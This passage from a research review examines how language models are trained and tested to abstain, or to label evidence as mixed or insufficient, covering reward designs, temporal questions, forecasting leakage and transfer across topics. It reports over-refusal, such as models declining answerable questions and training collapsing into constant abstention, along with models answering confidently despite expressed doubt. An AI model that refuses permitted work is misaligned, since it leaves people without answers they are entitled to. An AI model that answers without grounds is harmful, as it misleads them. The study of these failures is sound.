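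| Trained selector, calibrated | +0.042 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | |

All four arms did much better than the prompt alone, but the differences between them are inconclusive. Arm C, for example, scored 0.036 higher than D on average, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.084, but did worse in one of the three runs. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 points in C and 2.2 in D, so matching the reward to the prompt didn't make the model respond more to the threshold.

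One obstacle, which Terven and colleagues point out, is that the threshold affects learning only in groups that mix answers with abstentions. Suppose a group has five right answers, three wrong ones and no abstentions. At a threshold of 0.65, the reward is 0.35 for a right answer and −0.65 for a wrong one. At 0.85, the rewards are 0.15 and −0.85. Every reward and the group's average fall by 0.20, so the advantages don't change.

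The selector in the table is a separate set of parameters trained on 8,000 examples to judge whether the original model's answers were right. Its training was supervised and used about four times as many questions as the reinforcement-learning arms, so the comparison is uneven. On a second question set, the selector scored −0.012, slightly worse than always abstaining.

For gaps in a model's own knowledge, the evidence currently favours a threshold over reinforcement learning that rewards withholding an answer. A threshold can be adjusted, works about as well for deciding which questions to answer, and avoids the kind of collapse that Che and colleagues describe. The label "mixed" is different because the model has to learn it as an answer.

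### Training on single right answers and human disagreement

Training a model to find one right answer may make it worse at recognizing when reasonable people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's R1 family, whose training builds on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, with models trained on human preferences from the same starting points. The models had to predict what share of annotators would call a post hateful, see a certain emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another.

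On items where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the R1 models came closer to the human split in only 18 percent of 50 comparisons, compared with 62 percent on randomly chosen items. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because asking the other models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions. In a sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the R1 models tended to assume that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way, while the other models considered people's different backgrounds.

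The study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because it compared existing models that differ in more than one respect. Four of the five R1 models are distilled, meaning DeepSeek made them by supervised fine-tuning on outputs from the large R1 model. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with vote shares as the target, and their model moved closer to human votes. This suggests that the choice of target matters more than the training method.

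A well-calibrated model can still fail to show disagreement. If 60 percent of annotators choose a label, a model that predicts this majority label with complete confidence is right and has no calibration error, yet gives no sign that 40 percent disagreed. A model trained to predict the majority verdict on a body of evidence could likewise fail to show that the evidence is mixed.

### A reward for the right ambiguous label

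None of these rewards scores recognising conflicting evidence differently from recognising missing evidence. In TruthRL, AWA-RL, and Terven and colleagues' arms, the model has one way to abstain, and whether abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering depends on the model's chance of answering correctly. The calibration rewards don't include an option to abstain.

Park and colleagues reward abstention according to the evidence, but their scorer usually counts the evidence as sufficient if any passage contains the reference answer. Suppose two equally good sources give different dates and one matches the reference. Abstaining then earns 0 and picking the matching date earns 1, so training encourages the model to choose a date rather than abstain. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method of making records harder doesn't cover conflicting or misleading evidence.

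The training step itself could handle separate labels. The table shows the advantages under three possible rewards for a record like the one from Azar and colleagues, whose right label is "mixed". In this example, the model answers "increases" five times, "insufficient evidence" twice and "mixed" once.

| Reward | "Mixed" | "Insufficient evidence" | "Increases" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for either ambiguous label, −1 for a false direction | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
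| 1 for the right label, 0 for the wrong ambiguous label, −1 for a false direction | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 for the right label, −1 for any other | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

If TruthRL's reward treats the two ambiguous labels as one, it raises the probability of both equally. Giving a point for the right label favours "mixed" when that is the right label, but "insufficient evidence" still becomes more likely as long as most of the answers give a false direction. If needless withholding on directional questions also earns 0, an ambiguous label never loses points, and the conditions for collapse can still arise. With −1 for every wrong label, every label risks a penalty. However, confusing the two ambiguous labels is then penalised as heavily as giving a false direction, which is too harsh for most uses.

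All three rewards work only if the model sometimes writes "mixed". If it does so 2 percent of the time, the label will appear in about 15 percent of groups of eight answers (1 − 0.98⁸), and the reward can't favour it in the other groups. Training the model on supervised examples of mixed records before reinforcement learning could make the label common enough to learn from, much as Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that worked examples made refusals easier to control.

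## Tests across time

To use an ambiguous label correctly, a model also has to account for dates that change the right answer. Three gaps in time can change it: between the evidence and the date in the question, between the end of the model's training text and an event, and between a cause and its measured effect. Most experiments concern the date in the question, and few have a separate label for conflicting evidence.

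### One passage, different dates

TimeQA is a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change, such as who held an office in a given year. Each question comes with a long passage. If the question is who the actress Anna Karina was married to from 1968 to 1974, the answer is Pierre Fabre. For 1966 to 1967, the correct answer is "No Answer", because she had divorced in 1965 and hadn't yet remarried, but GPT-4o still answered "Pierre Fabre".

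The label "No Answer" could cover conflicts, gaps and false assumptions, and a model's score can't show whether it distinguishes between them. In the Karina example, the passage arguably settles the question by showing that she had no spouse. By contrast, *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the main study of abstention on TimeQA, defines unanswerable questions as those with contradictory or ambiguous information in the passage.

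TimeQA has an easy set, whose questions mostly name explicit dates, and a hard set with vaguer dates such as "early 1980s". Zhou and colleagues first tried four prompts on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. All four included an instruction to print "No Answer" if there was no correct answer. One prompt had no examples, one had an answerable example, one had an unanswerable example, and one had both. With only the unanswerable example, the model generally abstained more on both unanswerable and answerable questions. The prompt with only an answerable example worked almost the same as the prompt with both.

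They then compared two kinds of training. One was supervised fine-tuning on the passages, questions and reference answers. The other was reinforcement learning, which began after the model had learned from one or two thousand worked examples by OpenAI's o1. During reinforcement learning, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. An answer to an answerable question earned 1 point for matching the reference exactly and up to 1 more for sharing words with it. Needless abstentions and answers to unanswerable questions earned nothing, and every reply in the required format got an extra half point.

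| Model | Exact answers, easy set (%) | Exact answers, hard set (%) | Word overlap, easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 1.5B, supervised | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5B, worked examples and reinforcement learning | 43.4 | 35.8 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.56 |
| o4-mini, untrained | 44.1 | 37.1 | 0.63 |

The gap between the two kinds of training is partly due to how the answers were worded. The supervised model got fewer exact matches on the easy set than a model that always replied "No Answer", which would score 11.2 percent. But its word overlap had nearly tripled, which suggests that it often gave roughly the right answer in the wrong words. The worked examples also mattered, because reinforcement learning failed without them.

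Supervised training made the model abstain less, whether or not abstaining was right. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct abstentions on the easy set by 20 percent over supervised training, but on the hard set it made the model answer many more questions that had no answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a speculative answer is easier to produce on the hard set than a justified abstention.

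### How many unanswerable questions to include

Unanswerable questions made up 12.4 percent of the easy training set. After reinforcement learning on this set, the model abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions (38 percent) and on 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones (9 percent). Zhou and colleagues write that the model "largely ignores" abstention, which is somewhat too harsh. When they raised the share of unanswerable training questions to 50 percent, the model answered "No Answer" to all 2,866 test questions.

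The reward helps explain the collapse. Let *u* be the share of unanswerable questions and *s* the average reward for answering an answerable one, leaving out the half point for format. A model that always abstains earns *u* per question, and one that always answers earns (1 − *u*)*s*. Answering everything is therefore better only if

$$s > \frac{u}{1-u}$$

At 12.4 percent, *s* has to exceed 0.14, but at 50 percent it has to exceed 1. The published test scores imply that the model trained on the original mix scored about 1.04 on answerable questions. Even that model would have gained almost nothing by answering every question in the balanced set, and a model early in its training would probably have lost points by doing so.

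The best strategy at 50 percent is still to abstain only on the unanswerable questions, but constant abstention is much easier to learn. Once all four attempts at a question are "No Answer", the model learns nothing more from that question. Wrong answers carried no penalty here, so the collapse has a different cause from the one Che and colleagues analysed. Zhou and colleagues report no results for shares between 12.4 and 50 percent, which might give a better balance.

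### From TimeQA to other questions

Training on the easy set seems to transfer better to the hard set than the reverse. After reinforcement learning on the easy set, the model got 29.8 percent of the hard set exactly right, compared with 26.7 percent after training on the hard set itself. Training on the hard set gave only 27.9 percent on the easy set, compared with 42.7 percent after training on the easy set. However, these runs appear to have rewarded only word overlap. When the reward included the extra point for exact matches, training on the hard set gave 35.8 percent on the hard set, so the advantage of training on easy questions may come from the reward. These scores also combine answers with abstentions, so they don't measure whether abstention itself transferred.

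Zhou and colleagues counted abstentions separately on three sets of questions that don't depend on dates. The largest set had 3,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test on Wikipedia passages, and 1,531 of them had no answer.

| Model and training | Abstained on unanswerable (%) | Abstained on answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised, easy set | 69.4 | 22.5 |
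| Qwen 7B, supervised, hard set | 67.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, untrained | 82.7 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, supervised, easy set | 68.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning, easy set | 0.7 | 0.3 |

After supervised training on the easy set, the 7B model's correct abstentions rose from 193 to 1,062. Its false abstentions also rose, from 19 to 330, so part of the gain came from abstaining more often on everything. To estimate how large that part is, suppose that the model has some internal sense of how doubtful a question is and abstains whenever the doubt passes a bar. If doubt follows a bell curve for each kind of question, the distance between the two curves is

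$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, *F* is the same share for answerable questions, and *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart has a distance of zero, however often it abstains.

The distance was 1.08 before training and 1.26 after. If the untrained model had lowered its threshold for abstaining until it abstained on 69 percent of the unanswerable questions, it would also have withheld about 28 percent of the answers it should have given. The trained model withheld 22 percent. On these assumptions, training made the model a little better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but most of the extra abstentions came from a lower threshold.

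By contrast, supervised training made the 1.5B model abstain less on SQuAD, and its distance rose from 0.38 to 0.61. After reinforcement learning, it almost stopped abstaining, with only 11 correct abstentions and 4 false ones. When asked in one SQuAD question which country no longer uses the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol of pharmacy, the model answered "Netherlands", although the passage mentions only that the symbol is common there.

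The other two sets were MMLU, which tests school and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Both are multiple-choice, and Zhou and colleagues made about 240 questions in each unanswerable by removing the right option. Supervised training on the easy set raised the 7B model's correct abstentions from 17 to 42 on MMLU and from 7 to 33 on HellaSwag, but it also raised false abstentions from 60 to 92 on MMLU and from 44 to 134 on HellaSwag. The model still failed to abstain on more than 80 percent of the unanswerable questions in each set. After training on the hard set, its correct abstentions rose by only one on each, to 18 and 8. The 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning on the easy set abstained correctly 8 times on MMLU and 5 times on HellaSwag, with one false abstention on each.

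### When the evidence is newer than the model's memory

A passage may also conflict with what a model learned in training because the facts have since changed. For *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) collected 2,380 facts that changed in 2025, such as a baseball player's team, and a similar number that can't change, such as a birthplace. They gave models a short passage and asked them to evaluate it critically before answering.

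When the passage correctly reported a changed fact, the six reasoning models gave the new answer in 52 to 83 percent of cases. They repeated the answer they had given from memory in only 5 to 19 percent, and some of those answers were already right. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) notes that two earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether a supplied text can resolve conflicts between old and new facts.

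Accepting false passages was a bigger problem. When a passage gave a wrong birthplace, the models repeated it in 58 to 94 percent of cases. To find out where the models' reasoning failed, Wallat and colleagues had another model examine 1,000 written reasoning traces for each combination of model and type of fact. The figures are percentages of traces.

| Step in the reasoning | Qwen3 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
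|---|---|---|
| *Changed fact, true passage* | | |
| Notices a conflict with memory | 10.2 | 19.6 |
| Recognises that the fact can change | 29.4 | 90.9 |
| Uses this to judge the passage | 25.3 | 62.9 |
| *Fixed fact, false passage* | | |
| Notices a conflict with memory | 16.8 | 42.3 |
| Recognises that the fact can't change | 16.9 | 79.0 |
| Uses this to judge the passage | 3.1 | 3.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B usually noted in its reasoning that a birthplace can't change, but almost never used this to reject a passage that gave a false one. This is partly because the model can use the argument only when it can recall the true birthplace. It had answered half of the sampled questions correctly from memory, so a perfect reasoner with the same knowledge would have used the argument in about half the traces.

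Models reasoned this way more often when the prompt stated the current date and their training cutoff and asked them to consider whether the answer changes over time. GPT-OSS-120B's rate of correct answers about changed facts rose from 64 to 75 percent, and the 20-billion-parameter version's rose from 52 to 72 percent. These two increases are substantial, although Wallat and colleagues call the increases slight. The other four models gained less or nothing, and no model got much better at rejecting false passages about fixed facts.

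They also moved the current date and the dates in the passages forward by one, five and ten years. Qwen3 8B reasoned about change slightly less often after a one-year shift and more often after five or ten. This is one of the few experiments to vary a time offset directly, but it measured how often the model mentioned change and did not test whether its answers improved. None of the questions had "ambiguous" as the right answer.

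The form of the question also affects the answer. *When Facts Change* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports that in 32 to 45 percent of cases models gave an outdated answer in free text but chose the current one from a list. A model that gives an outdated answer may therefore have learned the newer fact, and a test that offers labels could produce different results from one that scores free text.

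### When medical evidence catches up

As new studies appear, the evidence on a question can go from insufficient to favoring one answer. In 2011, a Cochrane review on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children concluded that larger and better trials were needed. The 2019 version concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found 512 questions whose verdict had changed between versions of a review. Of these, 237 had changed from "not enough information" to a verdict for or against, and 160 had changed the other way.

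Vladika and colleagues asked eight models these questions without supplying the reviews. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32 to 41 percent of their answers. The researchers interpret this as reliance on old knowledge, but random guessing among three verdicts would produce the outdated one 33 percent of the time. The models also gave the newest verdict about as often as the outdated one, so the results don't clearly separate outdated memory from guessing.

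### Events after the training cutoff

*AbstentionBench* has a "stale" category for questions about events after a model's training. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, chosen so that nobody could reliably have answered them before the event. The researchers told the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know, then looked for the dates at which each model's accuracy suddenly dropped.

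| Model | Refused before the first drop (%) | Refused after the last drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 32.2 |
| Grok 4 | 6.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7 | 95.1 |

Two other models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused 99 percent of questions about the period after their last drop. But general caution can partly explain a high rate. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47 percent of questions about the period between its two drops, though it could still answer many of them. Grok 4 refused fewer late questions, but its refusal rate changed more sharply. The boundaries are also uncertain, because a developer may train a model to refuse questions about events after an official cutoff even if the model was trained on later text.

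A model's stated training cutoff is not a reliable guide to where its knowledge ends. Grok 4 gave a date one year before its accuracy dropped, and GPT-OSS-120B gave one two years before. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this indirectly by asking for the most recent instance of each of 18 recurring events. No model's answers all implied the same year. The fine-tuned models declined to answer 54 percent of the prompts and invented an answer to 5 percent.

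Directional questions are easier to guess, so a model's accuracy on them after the cutoff can't show whether it noticed that it was guessing. Lee and colleagues found that closed models scored lower on new papers in EconCausal, and scores were also lower on the most recent reviews in MedEvidence, but neither result settles this question.

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented events for 2030 to 2035, taught models some of them and rewarded the models for abstaining on others they couldn't know about. They then asked 258 unanswerable questions, some about further events before or after the end of 2035 and some about overly specific details. Correct abstention rose from 81 to 83 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67 to 75 percent for Gemma 3 4B, but fell from 77 to 66 percent for OLMo 3 7B. The results combine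 both periods, so they can't show whether the behaviour carried over to events after 2035.

### Pretending not to know the outcome

To test a model's forecasts on past events, researchers need it to ignore what it knows from after the forecast date. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. GPT-5.4 wrote critiques of candidate answers, explaining which facts nobody could have known by a given date, and Qwen models learned to write such critiques. At test time, the Qwen models answered directly, without writing a critique first. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model gave the true outcome despite being told to use only information available 1, 14 or 30 days before the event.

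| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 13.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 80.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on critiques | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Ding and colleagues call every such answer leakage, but a good forecaster will often predict an outcome correctly the day before, so some of the answers behind the high one-day rates may be legitimate predictions. The near-zero rates are also ambiguous, because a model that almost never names the true outcome could be either abstaining or predicting badly. The trained model did remain useful on a separate writing task, where it used fewer later facts and its claims became more accurate.

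This study comes closer than any other to testing transfer across time offsets, but its training data already contained all three offsets. The researchers instead held out the wording of the date limit and its place in the prompt, and leakage on the unfamiliar versions stayed between 1.0 and 4.5 percent. It is unknown whether the model would do as well with a limit two years before the event.

### Forecasts at different distances

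Training on forecasting questions can improve predictions about later events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on questions made from news stories. Accuracy and calibration both improved on test events from May to August 2025. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports lower calibration error on 965 held-out questions after training with several scoring rules, but its overall results don't separate near events from distant ones.

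*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) groups forecasts by the time left until the outcome. Brier scores (lower is better) generally improved as the event approached, for both models and prediction markets. In the final hours, the markets improved faster because they incorporated breaking news more quickly.

A forecaster's Brier score can improve as an event approaches even if its calibration doesn't. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an outcome probability *p* has an average score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. The forecaster is equally well calibrated in both cases but has more information in the second. To find out whether models become overconfident about distant events, researchers would have to measure calibration separately at each length of time before the event.

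### Effects that take time

There is least evidence about the time between a cause and its effect. In *Pre-Finetuning with Impact Duration Awareness for Stock Movement Prediction*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had an expert label 8,760 investor posts by how long the writer expected news to affect a stock: "within 1 week", "longer than 1 week" or "unsure". Several older language models predicted stocks' relative performance better after training on these labels, with one model's accuracy rising from 57.6 to 64.2 percent.

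These labels concern duration, not direction, and "unsure" describes the post rather than the model's decision to withhold an answer. There appears to be no published test in which models give the direction of the same effect at several time horizons, with "ambiguous" among the permitted answers. EconCausal's mixed label is too broad to isolate effects that reverse over time.

### A test with held-out time offsets

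No published study appears to train a model to use an ambiguous label at some time offsets and test it at others. Such a test could start with records that report a policy's effect on jobs year by year. Each question would name a year, and the right label would depend on the record for that year. Here are the labels for two invented policies.

| Year in the question | Used for | Policy A | Policy B |
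|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | Decreases | Insufficient evidence |
| 2 | Training | Mixed | Increases |
| 5 | Testing | Increases | Mixed |
| 10 | Testing | Insufficient evidence | Decreases |

Across the full set of policies, every label should be equally common at every distance. Otherwise a model could learn that "year 10" usually means "insufficient evidence" and answer without reading the record. The test should also use new policies. If the model fails on new policies at years 5 and 10, a second test on new policies at years 1 and 2 would show whether the topic or the distance was the problem.

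Looking up a figure for year 5 is barely harder than looking one up for year 2. A more difficult version would give only an initial effect and a range for its yearly change, as in the earlier example with years 1, 3 and 5, and have the model work out the direction. The year in which the sign becomes uncertain should vary across policies, so that the model has to calculate it.

Cochrane reviews could be used to test how a model handles the gap between the date of the evidence and the date a question asks about. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 questions with at least two versions of a review. A model could be given the 2011 and 2019 reviews on antibiotics and asked what the evidence showed in 2012 and in 2020. Training could use versions up to three years apart, and testing could use versions at least eight years apart. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving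 medical knowledge* (2026) uses a similar setup with clinical guidelines, comparing answers given with no guideline text, with only the earlier text and with the updated evidence. Giving the model only the earlier Cochrane review in some trials would show whether it treats an old conclusion as permanent.

In tests on events after the training cutoff, a model could pass by learning to answer "I don't know" whenever it sees a late date, so half the questions should come with a record that settles the answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may recall the outcomes of real events from before its cutoff, which makes those events unsuitable for training or testing. Events from a short period after the cutoff avoid this problem but may be biased by conditions in that period, such as an economic boom. Invented events like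 those of Zheng and colleagues avoid both problems, though they may be more predictable than real ones.

All three versions should include, for comparison, the untrained model with a good prompt, a model trained at every distance and one trained on the same records with shuffled labels. The behaviour has transferred if the model trained on years 1 and 2 does nearly as well at years 5 and 10 as the one trained at every distance. The results should give separate rates for mixed evidence, missing evidence and needless abstention, because a general shift towards abstaining can look like transfer, as on SQuAD. With 400 questions per label at each distance, the margin of error for a difference between two models would be at most about 7 percentage points, so the test could detect a large failure to transfer but not a small one.

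## Tests on new topics and tasks

A trained model can also fail on a new subject or a new kind of question. Researchers often call any unfamiliar test "out of distribution", but that term covers several different changes. Suppose that a model has learned to answer "insufficient evidence" for economics records from which someone removed the employment figures. The test could then change in any of these ways:

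| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Topic | Medical records with the results removed |
| Dataset | Economics records that another team collected and labelled |
| Reason for abstaining | Economics records whose findings conflict |
| Answer format | The same records, but the model writes free text instead of choosing a label |

Success on one kind of test is a poor predictor of success on others. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, before training it to abstain. It declined to answer 82 percent of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. On a more varied set, it declined 9 percent.

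A learned skill seems to transfer best to a new dataset when the subject and task stay the same. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a small classifier reads a model's activations during a maths problem and predicts whether the answer will be right. After training on school maths, it did nearly as well on olympiad problems as a classifier trained on those problems. When the task changes too, part of the skill can be lost. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports that an abstention score learned on one reasoning test ranked the questions in another very well, with an AUROC of 0.93. The rule for turning scores into decisions transferred less well. A version trained on MuSiQue scored 0.744 on the common-sense test HellaSwag, while a calibrated prompt to the untrained model scored 0.784. Zhou and colleagues likewise concluded that abstention learned on TimeQA is hard to transfer to questions that don't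 depend on dates.

The answer format can matter as much as the subject. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude models 18 data-analysis tasks and withdrew the data in some runs. Adding the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" raised the models' sensitivity to the missing data from 0.25 to 0.44. A model that doesn't report missing data in a free-text answer may therefore do so when insufficient data is one of the listed options.

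### Six reasons to abstain

*AbstentionBench* is the broadest test of whether models abstain when questions are unanswerable for different reasons. It draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and sorts them into six groups.

| Group | Why the model should abstain |
|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Nobody has a documented, agreed answer |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
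| Stale information | The answer may have changed since training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user is asking |

The underspecified context group is the closest match to insufficient evidence. In one example, the model has to say how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. No group is reserved for conflicting evidence, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can use the mixed label.

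The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. They abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in a set of known unknowns and almost none in a medical set called MediQ, with the other datasets in between. Llama's average hardly changed from 8 to 405 billion parameters. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) applied the same groups to two datasets and found similarly uneven results. With its prompting method, models were right on 64 to 72 percent of questions with unknown answers but only 17 to 42 percent of those with underspecified context.

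*AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from, and found that training them to reason reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but didn't help it abstain, and on one set of maths problems it abstained less.

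The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that such models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many more needless abstentions. So at least some of the failures come from a habit of answering, though the benchmark's creators doubt that a prompt can fix poor reasoning about uncertainty.

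An analysis of Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, suggests one likely cause. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention in most groups, but abstention on underspecified context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few questions of that kind. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, then reduced abstention more generally.

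### Newer models

These problems persist in models from 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions on questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, a set of maths problems with one fact missing. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning versions' better answers could account for part of that contrast. But they needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to detect that something was missing, and they continued reasoning after that.

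Reinforcement learning that penalised this extra reasoning raised correct abstention by roughly 15 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, and all answers were free text, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to other question sources or answer formats.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The answers to 300 of the questions depend on features added after the supplied documentation ends. Larger models answered the other 700 questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to how often models correctly abstained. When models had no documentation, turning on reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by 14 points on average.

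Many of these models denied that the new feature exists instead of inventing an answer. For example, Qwen3 32B was asked about copper horse armour, a recent addition, and replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game". Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no evidence for its denial. When they counted denials as abstentions, their findings about reasoning and release dates changed. Two tests can therefore give different results for the same model if they define abstention differently.

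*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* has results for some of the newest models. Its 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science all include an option to abstain. One version of the questions also lists the right answer, and the other replaces it with a false one. The table shows how often five of the eight models abstained, in percent.

| Model | Right answer listed | Right answer removed |
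|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average. This is partly because a model that doesn't know the answer can't notice that it is missing, but that doesn't explain Astra's result. The published scores suggest that when the right answer was listed, Astra answered about 37 percent of the questions and got 34 percent of all questions right, so it was wrong on very few. When the right answer was removed, it should have abstained on nearly all of the questions it had answered, too. Instead, it chose a false answer on 26 percent. It may have assumed that one of the options had to be right. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so a few of the "false" answers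 could be defensible.

### Training on unanswerable mathematics

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether a model can learn from mathematics when to abstain in other subjects. They started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some unanswerable, for example by deleting a number or making a condition vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged 87 percent suitable.

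They then trained four models by reinforcement learning, both on the original problems and with 10 percent of those problems replaced by unanswerable ones. A model earned a point for answering an answerable problem correctly or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. Each cell shows the percentage after training without unanswerable problems, then with them.

| Model | Declined: unanswerable maths | Declined: unanswerable factual questions | Correct: school maths | Correct: competition maths |
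|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

The unanswerable maths problems in the table come from UMWP, which people labelled, so the gain there isn't limited to problems altered by o3-mini. The losses on answerable maths were mostly small, and the larger ones were on a competition with only 40 questions. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen 2.5 7B declined to answer about 95 percent of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55 to 45 percent.

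Shi and colleagues interpret the results on SelfAware's factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all 1,032 factual questions were unanswerable, and all the answerable test questions were maths, so a model that declined everything outside maths would have scored 100 percent on the factual questions. The smallest model's results are another reason for doubt, because it barely learned to decline unanswerable maths, yet its refusal rate on the factual questions rose 19 points. Adding answerable factual questions would have shown how much of the gain came from a general rise in refusal.

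### Abstain-R1

Liang and colleagues did include answerable questions in one of their tests on unfamiliar data. They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples from parts of AbstentionBench, then used reinforcement learning on the mathematics data from Shi and colleagues, with about 30 percent of the questions unanswerable. The model earned 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, plus 0.7 if it also identified what was missing. It lost a point for declining an answerable question.

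The resulting model, Abstain-R1, was tested on Abstain-Test, Abstain-QA and SelfAware. Only Abstain-Test draws on the same sources as the training data. The figures are percentages before and after training.

| Test | Declined unanswerable | Declined answerable | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4 → 68.1 | 18.8 → 20.4 | 48.8 → 57.2 |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0 → 40.1 | 15.3 → 16.8 | 52.9 → 53.3 |
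| SelfAware | 82.3 → 91.4 | | |

After training, the model declined 59 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions from familiar sources, but only about 10 points more of those from new sources. On Abstain-QA, the bell-curve distance *d′*, which is zero if a model can't tell answerable from unanswerable questions, rose from 0.50 to 0.71, a modest but real improvement. On Abstain-Test, it rose from −0.43 to 1.30. The negative starting value means that the untrained model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones.

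Much of the gain on Abstain-Test didn't require training. With five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original model declined 59.2 percent of the unanswerable questions. Training raised that by 9 points and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 50.4 to 57.2 percent. But training without any unanswerable questions raised accuracy to 67.5 percent, so learning to abstain lowered it by about 10 points. The penalty for needless refusals also made the model decline fewer answerable questions. Without it, the model declined 36.2 percent of them.

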